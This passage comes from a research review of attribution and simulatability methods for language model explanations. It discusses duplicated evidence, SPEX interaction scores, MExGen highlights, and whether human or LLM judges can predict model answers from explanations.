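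The other two measures concern the model itself, but they use masked inputs. Random masks hide about half of the text, much more than an edit to one fact would change. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that nearly every text with "unknown" tokens was abnormal for an instruction-tuned model, and the Llama models here are also instruction-tuned. A high R² shows that an explanation predicts how the model reacts to masked texts, but the explanation may not predict how the model reacts to a passage in which someone has changed a country or a date.

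### Repeated facts in real documents

In practice, either of two sentences is often enough to answer a question. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in long documents such as company reports, where a sentence often restates a number from a chart. In a sample from one benchmark, 19.5 per cent of questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the evidence. An AI model annotated the sample, and two human reviewers who checked a subset found it had missed some copies.

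They then took questions that four models had answered correctly and masked either the marked location alone or every copy of the fact:

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the marked location masked (%) | Still correct with every copy masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0 | 20.0 |

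The samples are small, but the differences are large. Masking one location would have suggested that most of these answers did not depend on the document, which would have been wrong for 41 to 56 per cent of them. Yuan and colleagues note that masking can show that an answer depends on a fact, but not which copy of the fact the model read.

They also found that attribution methods based on removal split credit among copies. The Fourier sum gives each of k sentences that state the answer a Banzhaf value of 1/2^(k−1), so each of two copies gets 1/2 but each of ten gets about 0.002. The problem barely affects R², because a random mask has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of hiding all ten copies.

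In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose RISE as a remedy for methods that over-credit repeated text. RISE scores a piece of text by how much information it provides about the output once the rest of the text is given. Under this definition, exact duplicates both score zero. This contradicts the paper's own example, in which two speakers give a person the same directions to a café, and the first should get most of the credit and the second almost none. RISE therefore misses duplicated evidence, as leave-one-out does, and someone looking for the source of an answer would need a joint score for the copies.

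### Tests with natural wording

The closest this line of work comes to a realistic edit is a single variant of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading *away* from five people. The model must say whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The right answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever".

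Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. Scores from the original text had correctly pointed to a natural edit that would change the answer. The result is promising, but it is only one case, and they do not report replacing four other words for comparison.

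Other recent work suggests that group scores may not carry over well from one wording to another. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares interactions among the words of multiple-choice questions before and after a trivial change to the surrounding template, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 per cent of the large interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the score for "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the score for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

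Qin and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden instability in the models. Some of the instability may instead come from their type of score, which adds and subtracts the outputs for every subset of a group. The score for a group of four words combines 16 outputs, so if the new template shifts each output by a small, independent random amount, the score shifts by about four times that amount. This would fit their finding that larger groups were the least stable. Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients partly to avoid such amplification, since each coefficient is an average over all the masks.

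A model's internal features can also interact. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) studied features that a second network had extracted from language models' internal states. Adding pairwise terms improved predictions about new combinations of features in all 18 settings, but these combinations were changes inside the model, not edits to a text.

None of these studies computed group scores on an original passage and checked whether they predicted a model's answers to a set of realistic counterfactuals. The trolley puzzle comes closest, but it has no separate passage, and replacing words with synonyms doesn't change the facts. Qin and colleagues changed the template and recomputed the scores instead of using the original scores to make predictions.

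SPEX's formula would allow such a test, because mᵢ can also stand for an original fact (1) or a rewritten one (0). For example, a model might be asked whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC are from the same country, with an output of 1 for yes and −1 for no. If it answers all four versions correctly, its output is −1 for the original, 1 after either edit alone, and −1 after both. The coefficient of the pair is −1, and all the others are zero. The pair is therefore an important group without any important subgroups, and boosted trees did worse on this structure in Butler and colleagues' simulations. ProxySPEX's saving may therefore not extend to realistic edits of comparison questions, even if it holds for masks.

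## Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

Ye and colleagues used a formula and a threshold to turn attribution scores into predictions. Other researchers have a person or a language model read the explanation and predict what the explained model will do. They can then compare attribution scores with explanations that models write themselves, but the results also depend on what the predictor already knows.

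### People as predictors

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of two small neural networks. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the counterfactual test, the students saw an input, its correct label, the network's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version before and after reading an explanation of the original output. Half of the edits changed the network's output. In a separate forward test, the students studied 16 examples, with and without explanations, and predicted the outputs for new inputs. The network was wrong on half of the test inputs, so the students could not do well just by working out the right label.

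Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses on five kinds of explanation. LIME raised prediction accuracy by 11.3 points on the income data but by only 1.0 ± 9.6 points on film reviews. Explanations that showed a similar known example raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. Only the 11.3-point and 9.5-point gains were statistically significant, and even these are not very secure, because chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons.

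When the researchers replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with other words in one film review, the network's output changed from positive to negative. LIME, a token method, had listed all three words but given each a weight below 0.04, so a reader had no reason to expect the change. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

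### Putting attribution scores into words

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual test on reading comprehension. They made 1,204 pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions, each pair about the same passage, and Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answered every question. A judge, the language model GPT-5-mini, received the first question in a pair, a model's answer to it and the second question, and predicted the model's second answer. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer.

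The attribution scores came from MExGen, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. It has three steps:

1. Turn the written answer into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, this is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If not, the model writes a new answer for each altered passage, and the number is its similarity to the original answer.
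2. Score every sentence by masking it along with some of its neighbours.
3. Score the individual words of the top sentence in the same way.

For the scoring, Hong and Roth used L-SHAP, a cheaper relative of SHAP. The score of sentence s is

ξₛ = Σ [ S(A masked) − S(A and s masked) ] / Z

where S is the number from the first step. The sum covers every set A of at most K sentences within M places of s, and Z is the number of such sets of the same size as A. Because each sentence has a limited number of neighbours, the number of model runs grows only in proportion to the length of the passage.

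If two sentences state the same fact but are more than M places apart, L-SHAP never masks both together. Both can then score zero, as they would with leave-one-out. In a removal test on SQuAD by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, L-SHAP and leave-one-out both scored 59.9, slightly behind MExGen's version of LIME at 61.2.

Hong and Roth then turn the scores into written explanations. For example, one question asks who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the answer is Arthur Woolf. The highest-scoring sentence says that Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented his engine in 1805. One version of the explanation quotes this sentence in full and says that the model mainly relies on it. Another names only the highest-scoring token, "Arthur", and a hybrid gives both the sentence and the token. In a fourth version, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the same evidence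 as one fluent sentence.

The three models also wrote two kinds of explanation themselves, a short justification after the answer and step-by-step reasoning before it. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the judge's exact-match score, which is the share of the judge's predictions that were identical to the model's answer.

| Explanation given to the judge | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
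|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Evidence rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the judge most. For Llama, it corrected 332 of the judge's predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong. Hong and Roth also conclude that sentences are a more useful unit than words. That may be true, but the result for tokens is weak evidence for it, because in both of the examples they print, the top token is part of the model's answer, which the judge already had.

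### How much the judge learned about the passage

Hong and Roth say the judge sees the original passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, an explanation that quotes a sentence from the passage gives the judge information it otherwise lacks, which it can use to answer the second question itself.

One of their examples suggests this happened. Without an explanation, the judge predicted that a model would give 1890 as the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine. According to the model's reasoning, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, so a judge that had the passage would be unlikely to predict 1890. After reading the reasoning, the judge correctly predicted that the model would abstain.

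The rewritten explanations also support this account. They use the same attribution scores as the quotations but contain less of the passage. In the Woolf example, the rewritten version leaves out the invention of 1804, so it would not help with a question about that year. For Llama, rewriting reduced the gain from 16.9 points to 1.7. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average gain across the models from 13.8 to 16.9 points. The hybrid does not fit this account. It contains the whole top sentence plus one word but helped much less than the sentence alone, so the judge evidently responds to the format of an explanation as well as its content.

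As a control, Hong and Roth quoted random sentences from the passage to explain Llama's answers. These added 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the sentences MExGen chose, so the choice of sentence matters. But the difference does not establish that MExGen found what drove Llama's first answer. Two SQuAD 2.0 questions about one passage can be nearly identical, because the dataset's unanswerable questions imitate answerable ones. A sentence relevant to the first question will then often be relevant to the second. A stronger control would quote the sentence that best matches the first question, without using attribution.

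The gain from the top sentence also depends on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 judged the explanations of Llama's answers, reasoning still added 17.9 points, but the top sentence added 3.9. The two judges made the same prediction in 29 per cent of cases when they had the top sentence, compared with 53 per cent when they had the reasoning.

In another check, Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points for Llama itself and an average of 18.2 for the other two. Part of this difference arises because Mistral is harder to predict from anyone's reasoning. It is fairer to hold the predicted model fixed and compare its own reasoning with reasoning borrowed from the other two:

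| Model to predict | Gain from its own reasoning | Average gain from borrowed reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 20.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen | 22.3 | 21.0 | 1.3 |

Borrowed reasoning thus provided 87 to 94 per cent of the gain. Hong and Roth likewise conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model. The size of that smaller part is quite uncertain, because 1.3 points is only about 16 of the 1,204 predictions.

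They also trained a small student model to imitate each model's answers, with or without that model's explanations as extra training material. The student could already read the passage, so quotations from it gave no new information. Training on the attribution templates changed the student's exact-match score by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Training on step-by-step reasoning raised it by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral, so reasoning has some value beyond repeating the passage, at least for Llama.

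### Changing the question or changing the facts

Even a judge that had read the passage could not use this test to check whether the model relied on the highlighted text, because the counterfactual keeps the same passage and asks a question about different information. To find out whether a model relied on the sentence about Woolf, someone would have to remove the sentence or replace his name and then ask the same question again, much as *Did the Model Use That?* does with a user's suggestions. Whether a highlight helps the judge predict the second answer therefore doesn't show whether it correctly explains the first.

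The second question must also relate to the explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader should then expect the model to say that starfish swim too, and if it does not, the explanation was misleading. The test uses only follow-up questions that the explanation should help to answer. Hong and Roth drew the second question at random from the same passage, so an explanation could fail simply because it was irrelevant to that question.

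Four other studies from 2026 made different choices:

- Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that models answer from general knowledge.
- Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used short descriptions of people, such as patients who may have heart disease.
- Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used multiple-choice questions.
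- Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used mostly real conversations between users and chatbots.

| Study | What changes | Who predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, SQuAD | The question, with the same passage | Two language models |
| Hong and Roth, StrategyQA | The question, with no passage | People and two language models |
| Mayne and colleagues | One or two facts in the description | Five language models |
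| Hase and Potts | The question, or a planted hint | Language models |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Any part of the prompt | AI agents |

Mayne and colleagues' design is the closest to editing a fact in a passage. Each counterfactual is a real record that differs from the original in at most two facts, such as a patient's age. The predictors see both descriptions in full, so an explanation cannot help by revealing hidden text. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

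gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 87 per cent, the gain is 0.07/0.20, or 35 per cent. In tests of 18 models, the models' own explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This lowered the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. For Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent. They take this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Yet explanations from other families still provided 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, about the same share as on SQuAD. Leaked text cannot be the reason here. Models that agree on one case probably weigh the facts similarly in the next, so a good argument for their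 shared answer helps predict how any of them will answer the next case.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

Generative models can also answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so a changed answer is not always the result of the edit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points,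 and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points.

A predictor given only the conversation and the proposed edit did as well as one that could also use any of three tools for reading the model's internal activations. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly linked the two in only 0.6 per cent of cases where the edit had an effect. A highlight similarly marks words in the passage without stating how they affect the answer.

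### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language model judges are cheap, but they may not predict the way people do. In their StrategyQA study, Hong and Roth also asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to edited questions. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

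The average gain across all explanations and edits was about 30 points for the weaker of two language model judges and 15 for the stronger. On the questions that people also answered, a language model judge's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The judges' gains are therefore a poor estimate of how much an explanation helps a person.

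In that study, step-by-step reasoning was no better than a justification written after the answer, but on SQuAD it was far better. One possible reason is that the reasoning on SQuAD was longer, averaging 31 to 36 words against 21 to 26, and so had room for more of the passage. It could also include what the passage did not mention, which helps a judge predict when a model will abstain. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that the faithfulness of such explanations depends heavily on the model and the dataset.

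A judge can also ignore the explanation and do the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used text classification examples, half of which the explained model had labelled correctly, so a judge that always gave the correct label would match the model 50 per cent of the time. Without explanations or examples of the model's behaviour, judges still matched it more than 70 per cent of the time on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40 per cent of its mistakes. Adding LIME scores, written explanations or descriptions of the model's internal concepts made little difference.

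Replacing the class names with neutral labels such as "Class_1" stops the judge from doing the task directly, but it favors explanations that reveal what the labels mean. A dummy explanation that only named the predicted class beat every real concept-based method. The judges in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger judges may make better use of explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the model's mistakes and on tasks that the judge cannot easily solve from prior knowledge.

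Hase and Potts made it harder for the judge to rely on its own answer by keeping only generated follow-up questions on which the judge and the explained model disagreed about the correct answer. They then trained models to write reasoning that makes their answers easier to predict. For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the judge's accuracy on such questions by about 2 points. When the change to the question was a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, a measure that balances missed influence against false alarms rose by about 35 points. A planted hint is a single known influence that can be stated in the reasoning, whereas the answer to a new question may depend on many things that the original reasoning did not need to include.
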